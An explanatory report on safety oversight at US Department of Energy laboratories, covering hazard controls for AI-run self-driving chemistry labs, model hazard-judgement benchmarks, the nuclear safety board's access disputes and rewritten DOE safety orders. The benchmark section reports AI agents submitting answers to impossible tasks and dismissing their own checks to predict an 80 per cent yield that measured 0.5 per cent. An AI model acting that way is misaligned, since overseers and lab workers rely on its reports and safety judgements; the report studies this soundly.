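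Each step depends on the one before, and the first assumes that someone knows what the work will be. The policy requires evaluating the hazards "before work is performed". At Jefferson Lab, the accelerator laboratory in Virginia, teams begin by identifying the nature of the work, its schedule and its cost. For chemical work, the Department of Energy's *Chemical Management as part of Integrated Safety Management* (2006) sets the goal of analyzing the "full range and scope" of the hazards. When an AI chooses each experiment based on the last result, nobody can list the experiments at the start.

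One remedy is to have a person analyse each experiment as the AI proposes it, but a single reviewer could not keep up with A-Lab at its full capacity of 200 samples a day. Spending ten minutes on each sample would take about 33 hours.

The other remedy is to define the work as a range of conditions and analyse the most dangerous point in that range. This works fairly well for temperature, pressure and volume, because the danger usually increases as they do. It works badly for mixtures of chemicals, because a store of 30 chemicals allows 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 27,405 groups of four, and standard compatibility charts mostly cover pairs. In practice a laboratory needs both remedies, with an analysed range in which the AI may work freely and a person who reviews any proposal outside it.

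The fifth step also needs attention, because a self-driving laboratory learns only about what its designers set it to measure. Suppose a run overheats for a few minutes but produces an excellent yield. Unless someone has programmed the software to penalize overheating, the model records a success and proposes more runs like it.

### A reaction outside the analysed range

A hypothetical self-driving laboratory is tuning a reaction in small sealed vials. The reaction gives off heat, and if the solvent reaches its boiling point of 120°C, the pressure could burst a vial. The hazard analysis covers 12 named chemicals, temperatures up to 60°C and concentrations up to 1 mole per litre. Yields have been rising with both temperature and concentration, so the AI proposes a run at 80°C and 2 moles per litre.

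The first control limits the materials. The proposal passes because all its ingredients are among the 12 approved chemicals. If the AI had proposed a thirteenth, the robot could not have used it, because the staff keep only approved bottles within its reach. Weapon designers prefer this kind of passive control.

Next, software compares the proposal with the analysed range. *Safe-SDL* expresses each limit as a quantity that must not exceed zero. For temperature, the quantity is *T* − 60, which equals 20 for this proposal, so the software blocks the run. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that checks container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility in a similar way. The AI must be unable to edit these limits for them to be binding.

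The system then runs the proposal on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment, to help a chemist decide whether to extend the range. The worst case is that cooling fails and all the heat stays in the liquid. The temperature then rises by:

rise = heat released per mole × concentration / heat capacity per litre

Assume that the reaction releases 50 kilojoules per mole and that each litre of liquid absorbs 1.8 kilojoules per degree.

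| Run | Starting temperature | Concentration (moles per litre) | Rise if cooling fails | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the analysed range | 60°C | 1 | 28°C | 88°C |
| The AI's proposal | 80°C | 2 | 56°C | 136°C |
| The chemist's alternative | 70°C | 1 | 28°C | 98°C |

The AI's proposal would go well past the boiling point. But the simulation can't rule out every danger, because it includes only the chemistry people have given it. If the ingredients start a second reaction above 75°C that nobody has measured, the table won't include its heat.

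The proposal then goes to a chemist for approval. The chemist rejects it but sees that a smaller step might be safe. After a new hazard analysis that looks for side reactions, the chemist raises the temperature limit to 70°C and leaves the concentration limit unchanged. Changing the limits is one of the few steps here that might justify a second approver, because every later run will depend on them.

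During the run, a filter watches the AI's commands to the heater. *Safe-SDL* recommends a method called a control barrier function, which tightens the limit on how fast the temperature may rise as it approaches the boundary:

rate of rise ≤ *γ* × (boundary − current temperature)

With a boundary of 75°C and *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the vial may warm by up to 5 degrees a minute at 25°C, but only half a degree a minute at 70°C. If the AI commands more heat than this allows, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges a weakness in the filter, which assumes that the controls can influence the process enough. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no heater setting can stop the temperature from rising.

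The laboratory therefore also has an interlock, a thermal switch wired directly to the heater and the pump that adds ingredients. It shuts both off at 80°C without software. A switch set at 100°C would act too late, because the ingredients can keep heating the vial after the shutoff. If none of them had reacted by 80°C, they could add another 28 degrees and take the vial to 108°C, which is still below boiling.

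Suppose the cooling fails and someone presses the emergency stop. The robots stop moving, but the ingredients already in the vial keep reacting. The emergency stop must leave the ventilation and any back-up cooling running, so it can't cut all power to the room. The vial stays intact mainly because of the chemist's limit on concentration, which works even if every device in the room has failed.

The lab also needs a way to detect hazards. *Chemist Eye* (2025) describes using cameras and a vision model to look for fires, accidents and missing protective gear. Ordinary robot sensors are less suitable. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the laser sensors on mobile robots can miss a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill.

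### How well do models judge laboratory hazards?

If an AI reliably recognised dangerous steps, all these controls would be needed less often. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using images from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The tasks ranged from harmless ones to ones the robot should refuse outright. Models answered multiple-choice questions and, in a harder test, had to name the hazards in their own words and write a safe plan.

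| | Multiple choice | Overall score, open questions | Plans that passed | Danger level judged correctly, riskier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 77.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% | 72.1% |

The models did much worse when they had to spot a hazard themselves than when they could choose it from a list, while the human scores barely fell. People working in a real laboratory rarely have such a list. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in about a third of the riskier tasks. A robot that made the same mistake could carry on when it should stop and call someone.

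A second test, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), gave five models 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. The models were nearly perfect when a single reading crossed its limit, a job that a cheap thermal switch already does. None of them gave a warning when several readings were high but each stayed below its own limit, which is the case that calls for judgement.

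Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do now. *Crucible* (2026), published in November, tests more recent models on chemistry research. It is not a hazard test, but in some of its tasks the right response is to stop. On seven design tasks with no possible solution, agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement "cannot be satisfied". Agents also disregarded their own checks. In another case, GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might disable a catalyst, dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted a yield of 80 per cent. The measured yield was 0.5 per cent. An agent that wrongly expects a reaction to use up its ingredients can also underestimate how much reactive material is left in the vessel.

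None of these tests included the interlocks and human reviewers that a well-run laboratory would have, so they don't measure how often accidents would happen. They do suggest that an unusual experiment should not go ahead on a model's assessment alone.

### The 240-day review

The Genesis order's review of robotic laboratories was due by 22 July 2026. The order did not require the Secretary to adopt any standards found necessary in the review, and the department does not appear to have published the review or any resulting technical standards. The department's public description of the autonomous-laboratory challenge covers speed, data and economic competitiveness but not hazard controls for the laboratories.

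The closest thing to progress on standards is the research programme that produced the October awards. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces 2026 Lab Call on Robotics and Automation Testbeds* (2026) asked for reusable tools for safety and evaluation, including in high-hazard settings where safety limits human access. Robots have a clear advantage there because an accident can happen without injuring anyone. The call was already open in May, before the review was due, so the awards don't show that the review led to anything.

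The department expects the four winning projects to produce "safety practices" along with software, data and training materials. Brookhaven's team will compile an atlas of verified robot failures and test whether an experiment achieved the required physical result, not just whether the robot completed its movements. Oak Ridge's team will write "typed capability contracts", which presumably describe, in machine-readable form, what each instrument can do and what requests it accepts. If a contract included a furnace's highest safe temperature, the furnace could reject a request from any laboratory's AI to exceed it.

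These research results will not be binding, but the practices could still spread quickly. A $1 billion US-Japan research agreement announced in June will begin with laboratory systems powered by AI and robotics, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*.

The fourth project, led by SLAC in California, will automate experiments at X-ray and electron-beam facilities. Some decisions in these experiments take hours and others take microseconds, so people will have to set limits on the fastest decisions before an experiment starts.

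## Who checks the laboratories from outside, and can they still do it?

The Department of Energy largely regulates itself. At its defence nuclear facilities, such as the plutonium building at Los Alamos and the assembly bays at Pantex, the Secretary is both operator and regulator under the U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board*. Among outside bodies, GAO audits the department's programmes, and New Mexico regulates hazardous waste at Los Alamos. The state's top environmental official warned in June 2026 that the administration could curtail New Mexico's oversight, according to Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs* (2026). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the only independent federal agency that follows nuclear safety at the weapons sites from day to day.

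### What the board can and can't do

For about 40 years the government made nuclear weapons in secret and with little outside supervision. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) attributes the lack of supervision to the drive to maximise production. By the 1980s journalists were reporting contaminated air, soil and water near the plants, and unsafe work with radioactive material, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Congress responded by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in a law enacted on 29 September 1988 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023).

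The board is meant to have five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. It has about 130 employees, according to the campaign group SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $42 million, about 0.2% of NNSA's weapons budget.

The board can't license, fine or close a facility. Its most formal tool is a recommendation to the Secretary, who must answer publicly but may reject it. The department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the safety of the tritium facilities at Savannah River, for example. A recommendation can also stall without being rejected. In 2020 the board advised the department that its nuclear safety requirements were too weak to protect workers and the public consistently. The department promised a new order by the end of 2024 but had still not issued it in July 2026, although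 experts from industry, the department and the board had helped to draft it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Powers of Board*, the board can also set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary, hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. Much of its influence comes from less formal work. Its resident inspectors watch hazardous work, listen to employees' concerns and talk to managers. Three were stationed at Los Alamos in December 2025, including a fire protection engineer, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

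All of this applies only to defence nuclear facilities. The board has no authority over a supercomputer, a chatbot or a robotic chemistry laboratory. It would have grounds to review an AI agent that planned work with plutonium at Los Alamos, but only because of the plutonium. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, so the board reviews how technicians at Pantex take a warhead apart but not how Sandia designed its strong links.

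### Order 140.1

The first serious dispute over access began in May 2018, when the department issued Order 140.1 on how its staff should deal with the board. The order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. It also allowed the department to decide what the board needed to see and to withhold documents written before a decision was made.

That August, department officials testified that the order "does not hinder" the board, Scientific American reported. They denied changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order. The board's staff told the same hearing that they had struggled since May to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety problems at its plutonium facility, according to Insurance Journal (2018). ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) describes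 a 2012 recommendation that the department might now call out of scope, in which the board urged decontaminating a building at Savannah River because a fire there could expose more than 1,000 workers to dangerous radiation.

Bruce Hamilton, the board's Republican acting chair, called the order "a subtle attempt to say that the board doesn't get to decide". His criticism was the most telling because he wanted to cut the board's staff from 117 to 79, and so was hardly trying to enlarge its role. New Mexico's two Democratic senators asked Congress to block the order and the staff cuts, according to ProPublica's *New Mexico senators speak out over order*.

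Congress changed the law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The Secretary may now deny information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. Congress also prohibited the board from publishing deliberative material, which implies that the board has a right to receive it. Twice a year, the board must report refusals to Congress and the Secretary must explain them. GAO later concluded that the order had wrongly let the department decide what access was appropriate, and that the board had been entitled to deliberative material even before the change.

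The department replaced the order and signed a memorandum of understanding with the board in February 2022. It added a more detailed agreement a few months later. The department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*.

### A board of one

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had one since January 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers left when his term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), the board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees. President Trump had announced none by July 2026. Malone also blames the previous administration in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*.

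The U.S. Code allows a chairperson to use the board's powers without a quorum for a limited period. Malone reported that the power to issue recommendations would lapse by January 2026 unless the administration filled the seats. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told the Secretary that Summers had delegated the authority to set reporting requirements before leaving. The board can therefore still inspect, ask questions and demand reports, but it can no longer issue recommendations, its most formal tool.

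The administration does not seem to want to abolish the board. It requested $45 million for the board for fiscal year 2027, more than Congress provided in 2026, and the defence bill the House passed in July would authorise the same amount, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. The board's staff also proved useful when government funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026. NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors carried on with nuclear work, but the board continued its oversight, as it reminded the Secretary in April (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

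Relations were already poor by then. Lee (2026) told Congress on 6 January that the Secretary had not formally denied any request but that delays were hindering the board's work. The clearest case concerned PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where NNSA conducts subcritical experiments. NNSA's leaders were considering exempting it from requirements for automatic fire suppression and safe evacuation, although NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss the exemption, and during that time NNSA's leaders conditionally approved it.

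### The memorandum of 10 March

On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent a memorandum of instructions to the managers of the department's field offices, including those at all three weapons laboratories. They copied Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) learned of the memorandum soon afterwards and disputed it point by point in a letter to the Secretary on 29 April, with the memorandum attached.

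McConnell and Sosson wrote that field offices had complained that board staff were seeking more access than the law allows. They acknowledged that the department must cooperate with the board's lawful work, but instructed managers not to provide draft standards or deliberative information. They also reminded managers that the board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings, civilian facilities or the safety of atomic weapons. Any manager who doubted that the board had authority to make a request was to withhold the information and send the request to headquarters and the lawyers.

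The board's acting general counsel had raised legal objections with the department's and NNSA's lawyers on 18 March and asked for a meeting. The lawyers had not replied by the time of the April letter. Some career officials argued that the department didn't have to answer certain requests because the board had no quorum. That argument is weak when applied to requests for access, since the law requires the Secretary to cooperate and doesn't make that duty depend on a quorum. The lack of a quorum also doesn't easily explain two overdue annual reports, on preventing accidental chain reactions and on tritium safety, which the board had requested in 2022 and 2023.

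### Eight refusals

The April letter gave the Secretary 30 days to explain how the department would resolve the dispute. The Secretary did not respond, and on 10 July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent Congress the report that called its access problems the most significant in the Board's history. The report listed eight explicit refusals, all by NNSA.

| What NNSA withheld | Reason it gave |
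|---|---|
| A regular call on safety and operations with its sites | Only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Full versions of managers' reports from the Nevada site | Parts did not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| The full Nevada schedule for safety basis work | Same |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | Deliberative or pre-decisional |
| Planning meetings on infrastructure upgrades | Pre-decisional; largely about other kinds of facility |
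| Technical reviews behind two exemptions at Pantex | For internal purposes only |
| Meetings that plan subcritical experiments | An "internal review", with no further reason reported |
| Schedules for subcritical experiments | Beyond the board's mission and focus |

The board also counted requests that had gone unanswered for a long time as refusals. Its list of overdue requests includes one for the special study of plutonium pit production that Deputy Secretary Danly had ordered in 2025, which the department had finished but not handed over. The board acknowledges that later events had made two of the overdue requests moot, including the one about fire protection at PULSE.

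The Pantex refusal concerns the two permanent exemptions from the safety basis rule. One covers part of Zone 4, where the plant stores weapons and plutonium pits, and the other is for a project called the Material Staging Capability. NNSA's specialists reviewed the technical case for each, and its senior safety official then approved both exemptions. The board asked for the specialists' reviews by 8 May to judge whether the reasoning was sound. On 2 June NNSA replied that the documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

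Without the reviews, the board can learn that NNSA has exempted the two projects but can't check the reasoning of NNSA's specialists. The exemptions may be sensible, for instance if other controls already cover the hazards. But an engineer would look for evidence of that in the reviews, and because the exemptions are permanent, NNSA may have no routine occasion to reconsider them.

The Nevada refusals make it harder for the board to be present at hazardous work. A council of NNSA and contractor staff meets monthly to plan subcritical experiments. The board's staff consistently received the council's schedules until February 2025. When they asked for the latest one, NNSA answered that it contained information beyond the board's "specific mission and operational focus". NNSA also decided not to invite them to the council's meetings. If the board's staff don't know when an experiment will take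 place, they can't easily arrange to examine the preparations, though some of a schedule may well concern weapons research outside the board's remit.

### Do the department's reasons fit the law?

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* gives the board access to whatever it "considers necessary" for its responsibilities. The July report doesn't list a missing security clearance among the reasons for denying access. The only other ground the department could use is that the board's staff don't need the information for their duties, but overruling the board on that ground would leave it little right to decide what is necessary.

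"Pre-decisional" is the weakest of the department's reasons. The concern behind it is sensible, since officials may be less candid in drafts that outsiders read, but Congress addressed it in 2020 by giving the board access and forbidding it to publish. McConnell and Sosson also cite the executive privileges of the President and the Secretary, which rest partly on the Constitution, so a statute may not settle every case. Those privileges seem unlikely to cover a plant's weekly highlights.

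The Pantex refusal is not justified even under the March memorandum, which accepts that the board may review how the department applies rules in force. The safety basis rule is in force, and granting an exemption from it is a decision about how to apply it.

The department has a stronger case when it argues that some material is outside the board's remit. The board has a right only to information relevant to its responsibilities, which Congress limited to defence nuclear facilities, and a report on a whole site will cover other things. But if NNSA blacks out the passages it considers irrelevant, the board can't tell whether it has chosen correctly. For example, a broken water main may look like a non-nuclear matter even if it supplies the sprinklers in a plutonium building.

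The exclusion for weapon safety matters most at Pantex, where the board wanted to review the electrical testers that technicians connect to warheads. The board had asked NNSA, Pantex and Sandia for 33 documents, and NNSA had joined two rounds of discussion. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation to consider whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. NNSA had not announced an answer by July. McConnell and Sosson cite the sentence that excludes weapon safety from the board's functions. They leave out the next sentence, in which Congress gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons it needs for its work. The testers are also part of the approved safety basis at Pantex, so they affect the safety of the plant as well as the weapon.

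On the public record, the board has a much stronger legal argument, but less ability to enforce it. Neither the April letter nor the July report mentions a subpoena or a lawsuit. To go to court, the board would probably need to be represented by the Justice Department, which normally represents the Energy Department too.

### From July to December 2026

In July the board also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it "works with DOE on the document sensitivity review process", according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. A spokesperson for the board said that the department had not responded to the board's July report. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* noted that the department did not immediately answer a request for comment about that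 report. The March memorandum therefore remains the fullest account of the department's reasoning.

Several politicians sided with the board. Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, called for "unobstructed safety oversight". On 16 September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature unanimously approved letters warning Energy Secretary Wright and President Trump of an "urgent threat" from weaker safety rules and obstructed oversight, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

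On 28 October a fire broke out at the Savannah River site's laboratory, and the site declared an emergency and later reported the fire out (Hallas, 2026, *Emergency declared at South Carolina nuclear site after lab fire*). SRS Watch maintains that the fire released radioactive material and that the board had warned about fire suppression there. If the board did give that warning, it had enough access to find the problem, and the fire better illustrates the limits of advice than the harm done by withholding information.

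The department still inspects itself through an internal assessment office, which released reviews of fire protection at one site and operations at another on 21 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Nevada National Security Site*. These reviews are useful, but the office reports to the Secretary, who is also responsible for production. In late November Neugeboren reported that the board still couldn't get full access to the Nevada site. The board's next report on refusals is due on 1 January 2027.

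### How AI companies' evaluators compare

Outside evaluators of AI companies, by contrast, have no legal rights but in some cases have better access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, which had reviewed its risk report, would have access similar to employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

| | Safety board | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
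|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | Company's consent | Company's consent |
| Extent of access | Whatever the board considers necessary, but much less in practice in 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Yes, except protected material | Yes; company can require narrow redactions | Yes; company can redact confidential material and request delays |
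| Power to compel | Subpoenas and binding reporting requirements | None in law | None in law |

Outside review that depends on a company's consent has limits. When METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, while only Congress can repeal the board's rights. But a company that has publicly promised access has a reputation to protect, and it may want an outsider's approval to show customers and regulators, whereas NNSA doesn't need the board's approval to operate.

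### An AI inspector inside the department

Suppose Congress created an inspector for AI at the national laboratories and copied the board's statute. The inspector asks for the results of safety tests on a model that a laboratory plans to connect to its chemistry robots. Almost by definition, such tests come before a decision, so an official following the March memorandum would call the results pre-decisional. If the model ran on a computer that also served the weapons programme, the official could also say some of the material was outside the inspector's remit. The inspector might receive the results only after the robots were running.

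The law would work better if withholding information delayed the laboratory. It did not at PULSE, where NNSA approved the exemption while the board was waiting for a meeting. A rule could prohibit the laboratory from connecting the model until the inspector had held the full test results for, say, ten working days. The inspector would not need a veto, and a laboratory in a hurry would have a reason to send the results early. The law would also have to let someone other than the laboratory settle disputes about the inspector's remit, and let board members stay in office until their successors arrived.

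The board's experience may not show how the science laboratories would treat an outside evaluator. All eight refusals came from NNSA, which has a long history of disputes with the board and is under pressure to produce more weapons. Argonne or Oak Ridge might well welcome an AI evaluator who brought skills they lacked. Unlike the board, an AI company that lends a laboratory its model can make access to the test results a condition of the loan and withdraw the model if the laboratory stops providing them.

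## How have the department's own safety rules changed since 2025?

Inspectors can hold a laboratory only to the rules that apply to it, and the Department of Energy has rewritten many of those rules since early 2025. It started with the rules for construction projects, then moved to those for new reactors, and in August 2026 turned to the orders that govern everyday work at all 17 laboratories.

### Construction projects

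Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order on laboratory efficiency on 27 March 2025. The order raised the limit for delegated authority over laboratory projects from $50 million to $300 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* (2025). For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, the department now requires its own independent reviews only at certain decision points, as long as the work is going well. Projects above $1 billion must still meet the full requirements.

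Wright also told the laboratories to use "OSHA-Plus" more. This is NNSA's tailored way of applying the worker safety regulation to construction subcontractors. A working group got 30 days to propose faster procedures for agreements with companies and other outside partners. Wright cited cost, delay and the age of the weapons sites, some of which date from the Manhattan Project.

### Reactor orders that nobody announced

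In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to speed up testing of new reactors. That August the department's Office of Nuclear Energy approved its own orders on facility safety, quality assurance and federal oversight. These replace the department-wide orders at reactors and other nuclear facilities that the office authorises.

The department did not publish these orders at the time. NPR obtained copies and revealed them in January 2026, reporting that the department had already shared them with reactor companies. Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told NPR that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to win public trust. The department's Idaho office now has copies on its website, including a facility safety order that the department amended in February 2026.

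A standard for approving reactors followed in December 2025. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE STD 1271 2025* (2025), applicants can negotiate with the department over how to achieve a safe and secure design with the "minimum requirements necessary". The department says this will still protect the public. In January 2026 it also proposed removing several sections of Part 851, the worker safety regulation for its contractors, citing the reactor order as the reason, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026).

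### The August 2026 release

The department released the first batch of revised department-wide directives on 13 August 2026 under the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, formerly called Project Velocity. Counts of the batch differ. The figures of 46 revised and four cancelled add up to 50, but Berkeley Lab puts the total at about 58, of which 34 were in its own contract. Mergers of directives may explain some of the gap.

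At least one laboratory's contract changed five days after the announcement. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory in Illinois, lists more than two dozen new or revised orders that took effect there on 18 August. Eight others were removed from the contract the same day. One had required the laboratory to report accidents and other abnormal events to a department-wide system. Another had given staff a formal way to dispute technical decisions about safety, known as a differing professional opinion.

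Fermilab's list includes no obvious replacement for either order, although its orders on accident investigations and employee concerns remain. Fermilab runs accelerators, so its list is weak evidence about the weapons laboratories' contracts. If Sandia's contract lost the same route for dissent, that would be more serious, because engineers there have recently complained of retaliation for raising concerns.

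### What changed in the facility safety order

The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2012), last amended in 2019, set rules on nuclear design, fire, accidental chain reactions and natural hazards. The department replaced it with a new *Facility Safety* (2026).

| Subject | Old order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | Nearly all department facilities | Nuclear facilities in Hazard Categories 1 to 3, the department's main hazard classes |
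| Workers' radiation doses, in design | Within legal limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" | Within legal limits |
| Protection against radioactive releases | Multiple physical barriers | Multiple controls |
| Preferred way to confine radioactive material | Active ventilation | None stated |
| Responsibility for active safety systems | A qualified engineer for each system | A programme to control documents and changes |
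| Review of earthquakes and other natural hazards | At least every 10 years | At least every 20 years |
| Exemptions from the order at nuclear facilities | A senior nuclear safety official had to concur; 45 days allowed for expert advice | The official who approves the safety basis decides within 14 days |
| Substitutes for industry codes | A federal field manager approved them | The contractor approves them |

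The change from "physical barriers" to "controls" may matter most. A control can be a wall or a filter, but it can also be a procedure, the kind of control weapon designers trust least. A contractor could argue that two procedures count as multiple controls. The federal official who approves the safety basis might well reject that argument, but the old wording would have ruled it out unless a senior official granted an exemption.

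Losing the system engineers could also weaken safety gradually. Under the old order, each active safety system, such as a set of fans or a fire pump, had an engineer who knew its history and had to agree to design changes. The new order still requires formal control of changes, but it doesn't make any particular person responsible for noticing repeated problems, such as a pump that has needed repair three times in a year.

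Several important requirements remain. Designers must still provide layers of protection, and contractors must show that work with plutonium or uranium can't start an accidental chain reaction. A single failure must not disable the most important active safety systems, though the contractor may now approve a different way to show that those systems are reliable. Federal officials still approve each safety basis. Sites must also review natural hazards again whenever the data change significantly, so a site that learns of a new earthquake fault can't wait 20 years to do so. Both versions of the design rules apply mainly to new facilities and major modifications, so neither forced changes to existing plutonium buildings.

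The narrower scope leaves it unclear which rules apply to ordinary laboratories. The old order required automatic fire suppression in new buildings of more than 5,000 square feet, whether or not they held nuclear material. The new order cancels the old one only for the nuclear facilities it covers, so the old order might still apply elsewhere. But Fermilab's contract lists only the new order. Workers there still have some protection, because building codes and Part 851 also deal with fire.

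### Quality assurance and emergencies

The department's quality assurance order requires contractors to have a programme describing how they will train staff, check designs, calibrate equipment and correct faults. Under the Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2024), a contractor's programme counted as approved if federal officials did not approve or reject it within 90 days. The Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2026) shortens that to 30 days and replaces a yearly review of the programme with reviews "as needed".

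The 2024 order had a separate section on counterfeit parts, which required staff training and regular searches of stores. The 2026 order relies instead on a general federal purchasing clause about reporting faulty items. It also no longer names a preferred quality standard for nuclear facilities. The move away from that standard began before the current administration took office. *DOE O 414.1E* (McKeown, 2024), a presentation to contractors in autumn 2024, listed the end of the standard's mandatory use among the major changes, and the December 2024 order kept it only as a preference.

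All ten core quality criteria remain, including the requirements to check designs independently and to calibrate inspection equipment. The inaccurate gauges at Kansas City would still break the rules. A senior nuclear safety official must still agree to exemptions that affect nuclear facilities, although the department removed that check from the facility safety order on the same day.

The new emergency order relies more on measured results. Under the Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026), sites must report every quarter how long they take to activate their responders and protect people, and how often they classify an emergency correctly. Sites that perform well can qualify for less reporting and federal oversight, while poor performers get more. This makes sense for drills, which happen often enough to measure, but it is harder to apply to a major release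 of plutonium, because a site could go decades without one even if it was poorly prepared.

### What each side can document

The Department of Energy mainly argues that its rules had become needlessly complicated. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) cites more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. The department says laboratory leaders and subject experts helped with the review, and that strong protections remain for workers, the public and the environment.

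Past advice supports much of this. Several expert panels told the department to set goals and leave the methods to its contractors, and letting a contractor approve a substitute for an industry code follows that advice. But general advice to simplify doesn't show that reviewing earthquake hazards every 20 years is as safe as reviewing them every 10. The department's announcement includes no analysis of particular deletions and no estimate of the time they will save.

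Critics can document the deletions by comparing the two sets of orders. They object to the process as well as the content. The safety board had both orders on its February 2026 list of directives of interest, but a month later department officials told field offices not to give the board draft standards. Lawmakers asked the inspector general about contractors' influence, which is a reasonable question because the department says that laboratory leaders took part. However, it would be hard to simplify the rules sensibly without asking the people who follow them.

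Neither side can yet show how the changes have affected safety. The orders are only four months old, and serious accidents are so rare that a few months without one prove little. If other laboratories have also dropped the order on reporting abnormal events, outsiders will find the effects harder to measure.

### Fewer people to check

Shorter deadlines and more reliance on contractors place a greater burden on NNSA's remaining federal staff, whose numbers have been falling. In October 2026, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reported on the losses, which came while the agency had its largest workload since the Cold War. NNSA was exempt from the federal hiring freeze, but it hired only 35 people while 256 left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026). That is a net loss of about a tenth of its roughly 2,000 federal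 staff. Staff in mission-critical occupations fell by 13.6 per cent.

Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that staff losses had led NNSA to reduce its oversight of nuclear material security. One field office lost 40 per cent of the staff who did this work. NNSA was already short of people. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that the agency's planned budget requests fell about 200 positions below the level in its 2020 staffing study.

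The department's clean-up office is even shorter of staff, with about 45 per cent of its positions vacant. It had 856 federal staff at the end of fiscal year 2025, after losing 409 that year, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage*. Two years earlier, it had estimated that it needed more than 1,500.

Under the 30-day rule, such shortages could lead to quality programmes being approved unread. If one reviewer needed ten working days for each programme and four arrived together, the reviewer could finish all four in 90 days, which contain about 64 working days, but only two in 30 days. The other two would take effect unread unless the reviewer rejected them first.

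NNSA had an even smaller federal presence during the funding lapse of fiscal year 2026, when it furloughed most of its federal staff for the first time in recent history. Each field office decided which staff to keep on duty. The most important for safety were the facility representatives, federal employees who watch contractors' work firsthand. Six of the seven offices eventually kept some of them working, but their duties did not necessarily match the work under way. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Wright in April that some contractors therefore did "significant mission work with little day-to-day oversight". The board did not report any resulting accident. It advised the department to make sure enough people stay on duty next time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors.

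The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) keeps the facility representative programme, but the programme gives little protection if its staff are on furlough. Another furlough is possible when the current stopgap funding runs out.

### Was any of this for AI?

Nothing in the public record indicates that the department loosened these rules for the sake of AI. Wright signed the efficiency order eight months before the Genesis Mission existed, and neither that order nor the August 2026 announcement mentions AI. The reactor orders came from a separate push to build reactors.

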